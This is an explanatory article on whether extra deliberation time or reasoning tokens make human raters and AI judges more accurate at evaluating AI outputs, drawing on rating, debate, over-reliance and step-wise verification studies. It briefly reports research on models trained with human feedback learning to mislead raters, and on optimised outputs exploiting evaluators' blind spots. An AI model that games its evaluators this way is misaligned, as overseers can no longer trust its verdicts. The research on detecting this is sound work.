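# Does more time or more reasoning make a better judge of AI outputs?

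## What a deliberation budget is and how its effect is measured

People and AI models judge very large numbers of AI outputs, deciding whether an answer is right, whether a program works, or which of two replies is better. Developers use these judgements to train and select their systems, and it seems natural that a judge who thinks longer would judge better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave each rater three minutes to decide whether an AI model had correctly answered a question about a text. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce what people approve of.) The text, such as a short story, was about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, which most adults need about 15 minutes to read. The rater saw the question, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them, and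 earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

The rater is an evaluator, meaning a person, an AI model or a program that judges an AI output. Its verdict may be accept or reject, a score, or a choice between two outputs. Programs are the simplest evaluators. In the coding half of the same experiment, unit tests (small checks with known results) determined whether the model's code was right, with an average of 34 tests per problem. AI evaluators are called judges or verifiers. A direct judge gives its verdict immediately, as does a reward model, which scores how much people would like an output. A reasoning judge first writes out a chain of reasoning, and the length of that text, counted in reasoning tokens, is its closest equivalent to thinking time.

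A deliberation budget is the effort allowed for a verdict, measured in minutes for people and in reasoning tokens or number of calls for AI judges. Suppose the budget for the question about the story is nine minutes. One rater can think for all nine. Three raters can give separate three-minute verdicts and take a vote. Or one rater can spend three minutes on each of three different answers from the model and keep the one that looks best, which is a small case of best-of-n selection. All three options use nine minutes of rater time, but their effects can differ. A single rater with nine minutes can read more of the story. A vote cancels careless slips, but it repeats any mistake that the model's argument leads every rater to make. Extra answers raise the chance that at least one is right, but also the chance that a wrong one looks better.

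### Scoring an evaluator

Scoring an evaluator's verdicts requires an answer key, which is an independent record of which outputs are correct. The evaluator's true-acceptance rate is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematical experts mark 1,860 steps in AI-written solutions to olympiad problems. The experts marked 1,080 steps as correct and 780 as wrong. AI verifiers were then asked to mark the same steps. The counts below are calculated from the rates the paper reports for two of these models.

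| | Llama-3.3-70B accepts | Llama-3.3-70B rejects | GPT-5 accepts | GPT-5 rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 correct steps | 1,063 | 17 | 1,019 | 61 |
| 780 wrong steps | 701 | 79 | 166 | 614 |

Llama's true-acceptance rate is 98%, higher than GPT-5's, but its false-acceptance rate is 90%, against 21% for GPT-5. Llama accepts nearly every step, so it is almost useless for finding mistakes. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is still 61% because most of the steps are correct. A verifier that accepted every step would score 58%. Accuracy hides Llama's weakness even more when a larger share of the steps is correct. If nine steps in ten were correct and both verifiers kept their rates, Llama would score about 90% and GPT-5 about 93%. Pandit and colleagues found the same pattern across all the verifiers they tested. As verifiers get weaker, they stop catching errors and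 mark almost every step as correct.

A judge can also reach high agreement with humans by rejecting everything, if most of the outputs are bad. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, compared AI judges with human graders on a sample of 200 olympiad proofs, fewer than three in ten of which deserved a pass. A judge that fails every proof agrees with the humans 71.5% of the time. Grayzel therefore also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and gives such a judge a score of zero. For studying deliberation, the acceptance rates for good and bad outputs are more informative than any single figure, because extra thought may only make a judge stricter, so that it rejects more of both. The judge has become better at telling them apart only if false acceptances fall by more than the added strictness alone would produce.

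### Goodhart's law and the stronger evaluator

False acceptances matter most when a system is trained on the evaluator's approval. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops tracking what it measured once it becomes a target. Human approval becomes a target when a model is trained on it. The model becomes better at getting approval, and some ways of getting it have nothing to do with being right.

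Formal treatments usually assume that the true goal is available for comparison. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the true reward as a function of how hard a system optimises a proxy, and measures the failure by how far that reward eventually drops. Outside such models, researchers seldom have a true reward to measure, so they use another evaluator instead. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that in a well-known experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the "ground truth" was itself a fixed reward model standing in for human raters. Wen and colleagues use experts with no time limit as their reference standard. Some writers therefore describe the failure as a gap between two evaluators, in which the system learns to satisfy a weaker evaluator whose verdicts no longer predict those of a stronger one.

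The usual candidate for a stronger evaluator is the same evaluator with more time. This is appealing because only the effort changes, while the evaluator's knowledge, instructions and taste stay the same. If a rater accepts an output after three minutes but rejects it after an hour, nobody has to decide whose standards should count, because she has overruled herself. This approach also doesn't require an expert or an oracle.

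Whether more time helps depends on why the quick verdict was wrong. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) classes rater mistakes caused by limited time, attention or care as tractable. It classes poor judgement on difficult tasks as fundamental, because such errors can persist even with perfect information and extended time. The paper acknowledges that the boundary between the two classes is soft. A rater who lacks the mathematics to follow a proof may be no closer to a sound verdict after three hours than after three minutes, in which case her slow verdict is a poor standard for correcting her quick one.

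### Three meanings of "more deliberation helps"

The claim that deliberation helps can mean that average accuracy rises with the budget, or it can be the stronger claim that no verdict gets worse. It can also mean that the evaluator makes fewer errors on outputs optimised to pass. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

In Grayzel's data, a judge's individual verdicts changed while its average accuracy did not. Raising the reasoning of the judge Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 2,400 tokens to about 10,400 quadrupled the cost and left its agreement with human graders at exactly 84%. Ten of its pass/fail decisions flipped, however. Because overall agreement was unchanged, five must have moved towards the human grade and five away from it. Some of those flips may be chance, because Grayzel ran Gemini only once at each setting, and two of the cheaper judges in the study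 varied by about two percentage points from run to run.

Another judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did improve on average, from 72% agreement at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting on a separate sample of 200 proofs. The average would be the same whether this net gain of 24 verdicts came from 24 corrections and no new mistakes or from 40 corrections and 16 new mistakes. Losses can also be concentrated in one kind of verdict. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests AI judges on records of AI agents operating computers, found that more reasoning effort improved most scores. But the judges generally got worse at saying whether a subgoal was feasible, probably because longer reasoning led them to overestimate what could be done.

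Optimised outputs need a separate test because their mistakes are a biased sample. A rater might accept 30% of ordinary wrong answers after three minutes and 10% after half an hour, so the longer budget is better for ordinary answers. But a model trained against the half-hour verdicts is rewarded for producing the kinds of wrong answer the rater still accepts, and the false-acceptance rate on its outputs can climb far above 10%. No test on ordinary answers can detect this. Wen and colleagues tested for it by showing raters answers from the same model before and after training, under the same time limit, and comparing false-acceptance rates only on questions that both versions got wrong. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) also treats a judge's false-acceptance rate as a direct measure of how far it has drifted towards rewarding form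 over outcome. Casper and colleagues list the gaming of human evaluations as a fundamental problem, separate from mistakes made by hurried raters.

### Observed and imposed thinking time

Hard items take raters longer, and raters get them wrong more often. So a company that logs its raters' verdicts and the time each one took may find that the slow verdicts are less accurate, but this wouldn't mean that raters should hurry.

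An invented example shows how misleading the log can be. A rater judges 100 easy items and 100 hard ones. She spends 1 minute on each easy item and gets 95% right, and she spends 5 minutes on each hard item and gets 60% right. If someone had stopped her after 1 minute on each hard item, she would have gotten 50% right, the same as guessing.

| | Easy items right | Hard items right | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
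| Rater stops when she likes | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 77.5% |
| Everyone stops after 1 minute | 95 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 72.5% |

Four extra minutes of deliberation raise accuracy on hard items by 10 percentage points and overall accuracy by 5, but it takes 400 extra minutes to get ten more correct verdicts. In the log, five-minute verdicts are 35 points less accurate than one-minute verdicts because the two groups cover different items. Measuring the effect of extra time requires comparing verdicts on the same items after one minute and after five.

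Thinking time can be observed, where the decision maker chooses how long to take, or imposed, where the experimenter sets the time. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017) call these two kinds of data endogenous and exogenous response time in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*.

Chess offers unusually good data on thinking time and decision quality, since clocks record the time and engines much stronger than any human grade the moves. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, analysed more than 215,000 moves by professional players. In classical games, each additional minute spent on a move was associated with a drop of 2.3 percentage points in the chance of playing the engine's best move. After they adjusted for the computation the engine needed, the gap between the best and second-best move, and the time left on the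 clock, the drop was still 1.8 points. They suggest that a position can be hard for a particular player in ways that no such measure captures, and that players stop early when the right move comes to them quickly. Statistically adjusting logged decisions for difficulty is therefore a weak way to isolate the effect of thinking time.

More time can appear to help when it is imposed and to hurt when people choose it themselves. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared the play of 20 grandmasters against the same opponents in two tournaments, one allowing an average of 3 minutes a move and the other 7.5 seconds. The players blundered on 20% of moves in the slow games and 27% in the fast ones, and the fast blunders were about half a pawn larger. In world championship matches, where players divide up their own time, slow moves generally carried a larger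 expected blunder than fast moves. The exception was the rush before the deadline for the fortieth move, when the clock forced players to be quick. Someone who saw only the times and blunders from the championship matches might well conclude that grandmasters would play better if they thought less.

Even the direction of a pattern in observed response times can depend on which items happen to be included. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, studied the claim that generous choices are quick and selfish ones slow. People take longest when two options seem about equally good, so the researchers could reproduce, eliminate or reverse the reported pattern by changing the cost of generosity in the game.

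So the experimenter has to set the budget, giving the same items to comparable evaluators under different limits. The limit must also be tight enough to constrain them, as it was in the experiment on the 5,000-token texts, where raters used the full three minutes. A known limit changes how people work as well as when they stop. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann report that people under time pressure take in less information, do so faster, and attend to it more selectively. A rater who knows she has one minute may therefore do better than one who is interrupted without warning after a minute.

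The same problem affects the length of an AI model's reasoning. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gave people and reasoning models the same content-moderation dilemmas. People took 26% to 39% longer on the 20% of cases where a model's reasoning was longest than on the 20% where it was shortest, so length is partly a sign of difficulty. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) reports that wrong answers to reasoning problems generally came with longer reasoning, and attributes this to the problems being harder.

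*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) controlled for question difficulty by having each of ten models answer every question 16 times and comparing only answers to the same question. Shorter reasoning still tended to be more accurate. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) made a similar comparison and found that length mattered mainly on questions a model could partly solve, where accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of its correct answers. Both papers studied models solving problems, not judging solutions. Both also let the model choose how long to reason, so mistakes may have caused the longer reasoning rather than resulted from it. To test whether the extra text itself did harm, Feng and colleagues cut abandoned attempts out of reasoning that had led to wrong answers, and accuracy rose substantially. This suggests that the content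 of the extra text reduces accuracy, but it doesn't show what a larger budget would do.

For AI judges, experimenters can set the budget directly. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares judges with reasoning switched on and off, and reports both the difference in accuracy and the ratio of tokens used. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which studies judges that check AI-written clinical notes for omissions, tested exactly the same prompt under two budgets. With no reasoning and a cap of 1,024 tokens, the judge scored 0.546 on 151 held-out pairs; with high reasoning effort and a cap of 12,000 tokens, it scored 0.669. Because the prompt and pairs were the same, item difficulty cannot explain the gain.

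A token cap can be too tight to measure hurried judgement. *SLMJury* (2026) compares budgets of 10 and 8,192 tokens, and at 10 tokens the models that always reason before answering use up the budget and return no verdict. *OSWorld-Pro* found that some judges did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a small budget cuts the reasoning off partway. A judge may therefore score low under a tight cap because its reasoning was cut off, so a fair test of a small budget has to leave the judge enough tokens to finish.

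## Human raters given more or less time

Researchers have limited people's thinking time in reading tests, logic puzzles and tasks where an AI model offers advice. The largest benefit from extra time comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test with 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long texts, mainly science fiction stories, that average about 5,200 tokens. Some people answered under a tight time limit and others answered the same questions with no limit. Answering a question about a story differs from judging an AI model's answer to it, but a rater who cannot work out the right answer has little basis for accepting or rejecting the model's.

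### From 45 seconds to an hour

Five crowdworkers answered each question with limited time to read the story. They could study the question and its four options for as long as they liked, then had 40 seconds to skim the story or search it for keywords, and 5 seconds to choose an answer after it disappeared. They got 48.2% right, against 25% for guessing. Other crowdworkers read a whole story at their own pace and answered all 20 of its questions, which took about 50 to 60 minutes. Their answers matched the answer key 91.2% of the time.

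Pang and colleagues used this gap to identify questions that require careful reading. They labeled a question "hard" if at least three of the five hurried workers missed it but the unhurried workers could answer it. Almost exactly half of the dataset is in this hard subset. Question writers earned a $1.20 bonus for each question that met this standard.

The 43-point gap therefore overstates how much extra time helps on an ordinary question, since the writers wanted skimmers to get their questions wrong. The answer key also favours the unhurried workers, because it is the majority vote of their own answers and the question writer's. The researchers also dropped 883 questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found unclear, and they dismissed workers whose unhurried accuracy fell below 75%. As a check, they had three new people answer each of 367 questions, and did not count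 these answers towards the key. The new majority vote matched the key 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% of the time on hard questions. Careful readers evidently reach the same answers, although they would also do so if they all misread a story in the same way.

Workers given 45 seconds improved with practice. They scored 39.5% in the first round of data collection and 58.4% in the last, probably because they had found better ways to search. The researchers also included some easy test questions that a keyword search could answer, such as who spoke a particular line. The workers scored 83.8% on those, so 45 seconds is often enough for a person who knows what to search for.

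Hard questions usually depend on a limited part of the story. Unhurried readers said a question needed at least a third of the text in 26.1% of their ratings of hard questions and 21.7% of their ratings of easy ones. The hurried workers' problem was finding the relevant part, or making sense of it without the rest.

### One minute or two

Small increases in time have done much less. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions from a draft of the same dataset, but offered only the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. It tested a form of debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides between them. Human writers stood in for the AI systems. Each wrote a short argument for one option and selected up to three supporting snippets from the story.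 In the main experiment, 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds with the story before choosing an answer.

The researchers had tried different limits in a pilot with a separate group of 55 judges. Everyone had 60 seconds in the first round. Some judges complained that this was too little time to read the arguments, so the second round allowed 90 seconds on half of the questions, and the third allowed 90 seconds on half and 120 on the rest. Parrish and colleagues write in their discussion that raising the limit from 60 to 120 seconds made virtually no difference to accuracy, and that judges tended to do slightly worse at 120 seconds than at 90. Their appendix, however, describes small gains from longer limits, mostly among judges who saw the story without snippets or arguments.

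The pilot is a weak test of a one-minute limit against a two-minute limit because no round compared them directly. Between the first round and the third, the judges gained practice and the writers received feedback on which arguments had worked. More skilled judges would raise accuracy and more persuasive arguments for wrong answers would lower it, so either change could hide a small effect of time.

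Simple arithmetic also predicts a small effect. Suppose the story takes 15 minutes to read and a single sentence settles the question. Suppose also that the judge reads at normal speed from a random point, and guesses between the two options if she never reaches that sentence.

| Time with the story | Share of the story read | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7% | 53% |
| 2 minutes | 13% | 57% |
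| 5 minutes | 33% | 67% |
| 15 minutes | 100% | 100% |

The second minute adds about 3 percentage points, which a pilot study could easily miss, while reading the whole story adds 47. Real judges do better than this under short time limits because they search for keywords instead of reading straight through. But the example shows how an hour can help enormously even when an extra minute does almost nothing, because two minutes is still far too short to read the story.

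A longer limit would also not have helped many judges, because they submitted their answers before time ran out. In the main experiment, the median judge took 69 of the 90 seconds allowed when given only the story, and 54 when given the story and snippets. Judges earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, so they could earn more by moving on quickly than by reading further.

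The snippets raised accuracy more than the extra time had. With the story alone, judges scored between 62.5% and 70.2%, depending on the method the researchers used to choose the wrong option. With snippets, they scored between 72.3% and 74.0% and answered faster. The people who picked the snippets had read the whole story, so each judge benefited from someone else's reading time. Adding the arguments brought no further gain.

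A follow-up by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave judges far more time, up to five minutes for each verdict. The researchers hired 32 judges and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. Those 16 had needed a median of 117 seconds with the story in the pilot, so the new limit rarely constrained them. Judges who saw the story and snippets answered 74.8% of questions correctly and 17.1% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. They were right on about 81% of the questions they answered. Judges who also read arguments did no better. The study did not compare five minutes with a shorter limit, but it shows that selected judges with time to spare still did worse than people who had read the whole story.

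The full readers did not spend much longer per question. An hour on 20 questions is three minutes each, the same time that Wen and colleagues gave their raters. But the full readers could use one reading to answer all 20 questions. A rater who spends an hour on 20 questions about 20 different stories can read only a fifth of each. So an employer who gives each rater a batch of outputs about the same document can have much more of it read for the same wages.

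Recorded reading times suggest that there is also a minimum time below which a verdict is little more than a guess. In Tabach (2026), *Can Humans Detect AI?*, 251 judges compared pairs of opinion pieces and chose the one they thought a human had written. Both writers had access to the same AI chatbot, but one had been warned that an AI detection tool would scan the result. Overall, judges chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. The fastest quarter of verdicts took less than 10.6 seconds, barely longer than the page's mandatory 10-second wait, and were split almost evenly. In each of the three slower quarters, judges chose the warned writer's piece 55% to 57% of the time.

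This result is observational, because the judges chose their own pace. It also doesn't measure accuracy, since most of the pieces on both sides contained AI text. It does show that almost instant verdicts had no consistent relation to the writing, and that reading for longer than the minimum brought no steady increase. Parrish and colleagues, also using observational evidence, found no correlation between judges' average time and their accuracy.

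### Accepting an AI's suggestion under time pressure

Raters often see the AI's answer before forming their own view. Anchoring is the tendency to start from a suggested answer and adjust too little. If adjusting takes effort, a rater in a hurry will probably stop sooner and accept more bad suggestions.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) tested this with 47 crowdworkers, who used ten facts about each student, such as past failures and hours of study, to predict whether the student would pass a course. They also saw an AI model's prediction for each student. They first practised on 15 students with feedback and were told that the model was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students in four blocks, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. The order of the time limits was random, and nobody could move on early.

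In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed the model's correct prediction. Participants rejected 48% of these false suggestions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other 28 cases, they rejected about 10% of the suggestions at every limit, so the extra 15 seconds helped them catch the planted errors rather than making them reject more of everything. The estimate is imprecise because each person saw only two reversed predictions at each limit, and the data are compatible with an effect close to zero.

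The other 28 cases, in which the predictions were not reversed, are less encouraging. Across all 36 cases, 58.3% of the predictions that participants saw were correct, so seven of these 28 were also wrong. If participants rejected about a tenth of the 28, or about three, they accepted at least four of the model's seven errors on average, even with 25 seconds. More time helped participants use what they already knew, and the reversed predictions were easier to catch because the facts on the screen pointed the other way. When the model made its own mistake, those facts had led to it, and participants with no other information had little reason to object.

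*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) used logic puzzles with all the necessary information on the screen. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by matching symptoms to a list of rules. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable but inferior one scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.7. Over-reliance is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that a participant followed.

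In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Half of the conditions added two timers, one for the whole session and one for a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. Participants could exceed the suggested limit, but the timer's numbers then turned red.

| Help from the AI | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers | Over-reliance, no timers | Over-reliance, timers |
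|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Recommendation shown at the start | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Recommendation shown after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Time pressure lowered the average score by 15 points for people working alone, but by only 3 for people who saw an AI recommendation at the start. However, the second group's over-reliance on the AI rose by 18 points. About 40 of every 100 recommendations were wrong or inferior, and participants followed roughly 16 of those without a timer and 24 with one. Their average score barely fell because following the AI was usually a good way to save time. The increase from 16 to 24 matters much more than the score for someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

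Under time pressure, asking participants to answer before they saw the AI's recommendation kept over-reliance lower, but added 14 seconds per puzzle. An exploratory analysis suggests that this mainly helps people who rely heavily on the AI. On hard puzzles with timers, the half of participants with higher over-reliance scored about 55% when they saw the recommendation first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half gained little. Some of the benefit may come from the order as well as the extra time, because people who have already solved the puzzle can compare their own answer with the recommendation.

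Removing a time limit doesn't necessarily restore careful work. In their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched timers on and off between five-minute blocks for the same 159 people. Participants who began without timers worked more slowly in the first block, but after a block with timers, they kept up the faster pace even when the timers were removed. A company that trains its raters under a tight quota and later relaxes it may therefore see less improvement than it expects.

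A time limit can also make people hurry more than it requires. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. They earned 50 cents for each correct decision. For a third of the reviews, they had to finish within 30 seconds to get the money, which was about as long as they took without a limit. With the limit, they took only 20 seconds on average. Their accuracy fell slightly, and they became worse at telling good advice from bad. Among people who saw an explanation written by ChatGPT alongside the advice, the time limit led them to accept significantly less of the correct advice that would have fixed a mistake, and to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one significantly more often.

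Haduong and Smith also slowed people down without telling them to, by taking 80 cents from participants for each wrong answer on another third of the reviews. Participants spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The threat of losing money may have affected them in other ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of time. The task helps explain the result, though, because extra time is of little use to people who don't know which features give away a fake review. People typically spot fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, little better than chance. Some participants looked for typing errors, others for specific details, and several admitted they were guessing.

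### Errors that survive unlimited time

Casper and colleagues report that human raters with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in AI-written summaries, so hurry is not the only cause of mistakes. The finding comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained AI models to write critiques of summaries. Even with unlimited time, a rater may stop long before she has checked every sentence against the original text.

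Casper and colleagues cite this result as evidence of a fundamental limit on human judgement. But the rest of the experiment suggests a limit that help can partly remove. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports a large increase in the flaws people found when they were shown critiques written by the models, both in ordinary summaries and in summaries that human writers had made misleading on purpose. People who recognise an error once a critique points to it must already have had the knowledge to understand it, but either hadn't looked in the right place or hadn't thought to make the comparison. A persuasive critique can also lead people to report flaws that aren't there, so reporting more flaws doesn't by itself show that their judgement has improved.

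Lack of knowledge is harder to fix. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos, first on their own and then with scores and comments from an AI judge. One video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that cells copy their DNA during a stage called prophase I. They actually copy it before division begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge caught the mistake. Watching the video again would not have helped these raters unless they had looked up the biology.

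Raters in the same study also made errors that a lack of specialised knowledge cannot explain. Dong and colleagues secretly changed some of the AI judge's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They kept only the 26 changes that raters could check against the video without outside knowledge of the subject. The raters knew that the AI could be wrong and had instructions to verify its scores. They disagreed with 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the scores that were close to correct. Larger errors were easier to spot, but raters still caught only 55% of the scores that were off by four points.

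These figures come from one setting, and the researchers did not vary how long raters had, so they don't show how many more errors raters would have found with another half hour. They do rule out a lack of subject knowledge as the main reason raters missed errors. The raters had 10 scores to check for each video, on matters such as pacing and the quality of examples. Their independent ratings often differed, so some raters may have seen the relevant evidence and found the altered score reasonable.

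Raters can therefore fail because they don't know enough, miss the right detail, or don't know where to look. Removing a time limit gives them a chance to solve the last two problems, but it helps much less with missing knowledge unless they realise what they don't know and can find it out. The meiosis raters had no reason to research the timing of DNA copying if the explanation sounded right to them.

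### What extra minutes buy

To catch an error, a rater has to reach the relevant part of the output or its source, check it, and recognise that something is wrong. Extra time helps most directly with reaching the relevant part. Until she has read everything, each extra minute lets her cover about the same amount of new text, and the *QuALITY* readers made their large gains at this stage. Good searching and well-chosen snippets get her to the relevant part faster, so they can replace some of the reading.

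More time lets a rater check more of an output, provided that she knows what to check. A rater who has read a whole summary may have compared only half of its claims with the source, and she can use additional minutes to compare the rest. The participants in the alien puzzles had an obvious use for their time because they had a full list of rules to work through, while the participants judging hotel reviews had no such list.

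After that, extra time lets the rater reread, which helps only if she notices something she missed before. Suppose a story takes 15 minutes to read, and a hypothetical rater checks half of the relevant details on each reading and recognises nine out of ten errors when she checks the right detail. The table shows her chance of catching an error, and the chances for two other raters.

| Rater | 3 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
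|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises 9 in 10 errors, checks a fresh random half at each reading | 9% | 45% | 68% | 84% |
| Recognises 9 in 10 errors, checks the same half at each reading | 9% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Recognises 1 in 10 errors, checks a fresh random half at each reading | 1% | 5% | 8% | 9% |

All three raters benefit from the first 15 minutes, although the third gains very little. After that, the first rater keeps improving because each reading covers some of the details she skipped before. The second rater gains nothing from another 45 minutes because she misses the same details every time. The third rater would still miss nine errors in ten after a week of reading.

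Second looks have had modest effects. In the two-turn debate study, judges gave a verdict, saw more material, and then gave a second verdict, with up to five minutes for each. Among judges who saw no arguments, 74.8% of verdicts were correct both times. When Parrish and colleagues changed the payments so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the share of correct verdicts rose from 63.3% to 66.7% on the second look. The share of wrong verdicts stayed at 13.7%, and judges abstained less often. Judges seem to have resolved some doubts on the second look without making fewer mistakes, although the differences between first and second verdicts were not statistically significant.

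Raters in Dong and colleagues' study reconsidered their video ratings with the AI judge's comments in front of them. On average, their ratings moved closer to the reference scores, and the typical error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. No comparison group rated the videos twice without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come just from rating them again. Raters left most ratings unchanged, revising 17% when the AI's score was close to correct and 21% when the researchers had altered it. Extra time improves ratings only if raters are willing to change their minds, and they can just as easily use it to defend their first ratings.

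## Longer reasoning before a single AI verdict

Letting an AI judge reason for longer usually means letting it write more text before its verdict. The judge normally has all the material in its prompt from the start, whereas a hurried human rater may never reach the relevant paragraph of a story. The judge can use the extra text to work through the material, for example by redoing a calculation or comparing an answer with each part of a request.

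### From prompt to score

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple reasoning judge. The prompt contains a problem and a proposed solution, and asks for "1" if the solution is correct and "0" if it is not. The judge writes out its reasoning and then gives the verdict. A language model produces one token at a time, each based on all the text before it, so the judge's reasoning is part of what determines its verdict.

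The digit only says accept or reject, but the model's internal numbers give a finer score. Before each token, the model assigns every possible token a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. Kim and colleagues take the logits of "1" and "0", written here as ℓ₁ and ℓ₀, and calculate:

score = e^ℓ₁ / (e^ℓ₀ + e^ℓ₁)

If the logits are 4 for "1" and 2 for "0", the score is 0.88. If they are equal, it is 0.5. Two solutions that both receive a "1" might score 0.97 and 0.62, so a system can use the scores to rank candidates. A score of 0.88 doesn't necessarily mean the solution has an 88% chance of being right. To measure the actual chance, you have to check many solutions with similar scores against an answer key.

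A direct judge produces its score without reasoning first, usually through an extra component trained on labelled examples. The reasoning judges in this study had no such training. They were general-purpose reasoning models prompted to evaluate.

### One step at a time

A judge can also examine each step of a solution separately. Kim and colleagues split the solution into steps, either at blank lines or by having another model mark the boundaries. For each step, the judge sees the problem and the solution up to and including that step, reasons about whether the step is sound, and gives it a score. An eight-step solution therefore needs eight separate chains of reasoning.

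Scoring the whole solution requires merging the step scores. A common method takes the lowest score, which treats one wrong step as enough to ruin a solution. Kim and colleagues got better results by converting the scores to log-odds, averaging them, and converting the average back. Suppose four steps score 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10. The lowest-score method gives 0.10, while the averaging method gives 0.84. Averaging protects a correct solution from one false alarm, but it can hide a real error among good steps. To balance these effects, the researchers' full method averages the merged score with the score from a separate reading of the whole solution.

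They tested step-by-step evaluation on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 AI-written maths solutions averaging about 7.6 steps each. The judge has to name the first wrong step or say that there is none, so the step judgements don't need to be merged. The benchmark's F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, and heavily penalises a judge that is good at only one.

| Judge | F1, whole solution in one pass | F1, each step separately |
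|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.8 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 78.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 79.3 |

The first two judges are ordinary chat models and the other three are reasoning models. Every judge improved, and QwQ-32B overtook a direct judge more than twice its size, which had scored 78.3 after extensive training on this kind of task. Checking steps separately takes about eight times as many calls, so the researchers also had QwQ-32B judge each whole solution eight times and take a vote. This used about as much computation but scored only 76.8, which suggests that examining each step separately matters as well as the extra computation.

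The gain also depended on how hard the problems were. On the hardest of the four sets in ProcessBench, separate checks raised the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 67.7 to 75.0. On the easiest set, which has grade-school problems, they lowered it from 83.9 to 80.3.

Separate checks can do harm by raising false alarms, which add up over a long solution. The table below shows three hypothetical judges that reject a solution if they object to any of its eight steps. Mistakes on different steps are assumed to be independent.

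| Judge's skill at each step | Accepts a correct solution | Accepts a solution with one wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 9 in 10 errors, objects to 1 in 100 sound steps | 92% | 9% |
| Catches 9 in 10 errors, objects to 1 in 20 sound steps | 66% | 7% |
| Catches 2 in 10 errors, objects to 1 in 100 sound steps | 92% | 75% |

The second judge correctly accepts 95% of sound steps but still rejects a third of correct solutions. The third examines every step but misses most errors.

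Pandit and colleagues asked AI judges to find the first error in olympiad solutions, either directly or by giving a verdict on every step. Asking for a verdict on every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered that of a weaker model, Seed-OSS-36B, from 45.2 to 33.6. They argue that this prompt makes a judge inspect each step more closely, which helps only if the judge can assess the steps well.

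Strong judges can become too strict as well. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave six models three grading prompts. The strictest prompt, which required step-by-step evaluation, lowered accuracy the most, by 27.3% for GPT-5.2 at high effort, because the judges rejected many correct proofs. The researchers suggest that a judge focusing on single steps may miss how the proof's overall structure resolves an apparent gap.

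### Raising the effort setting

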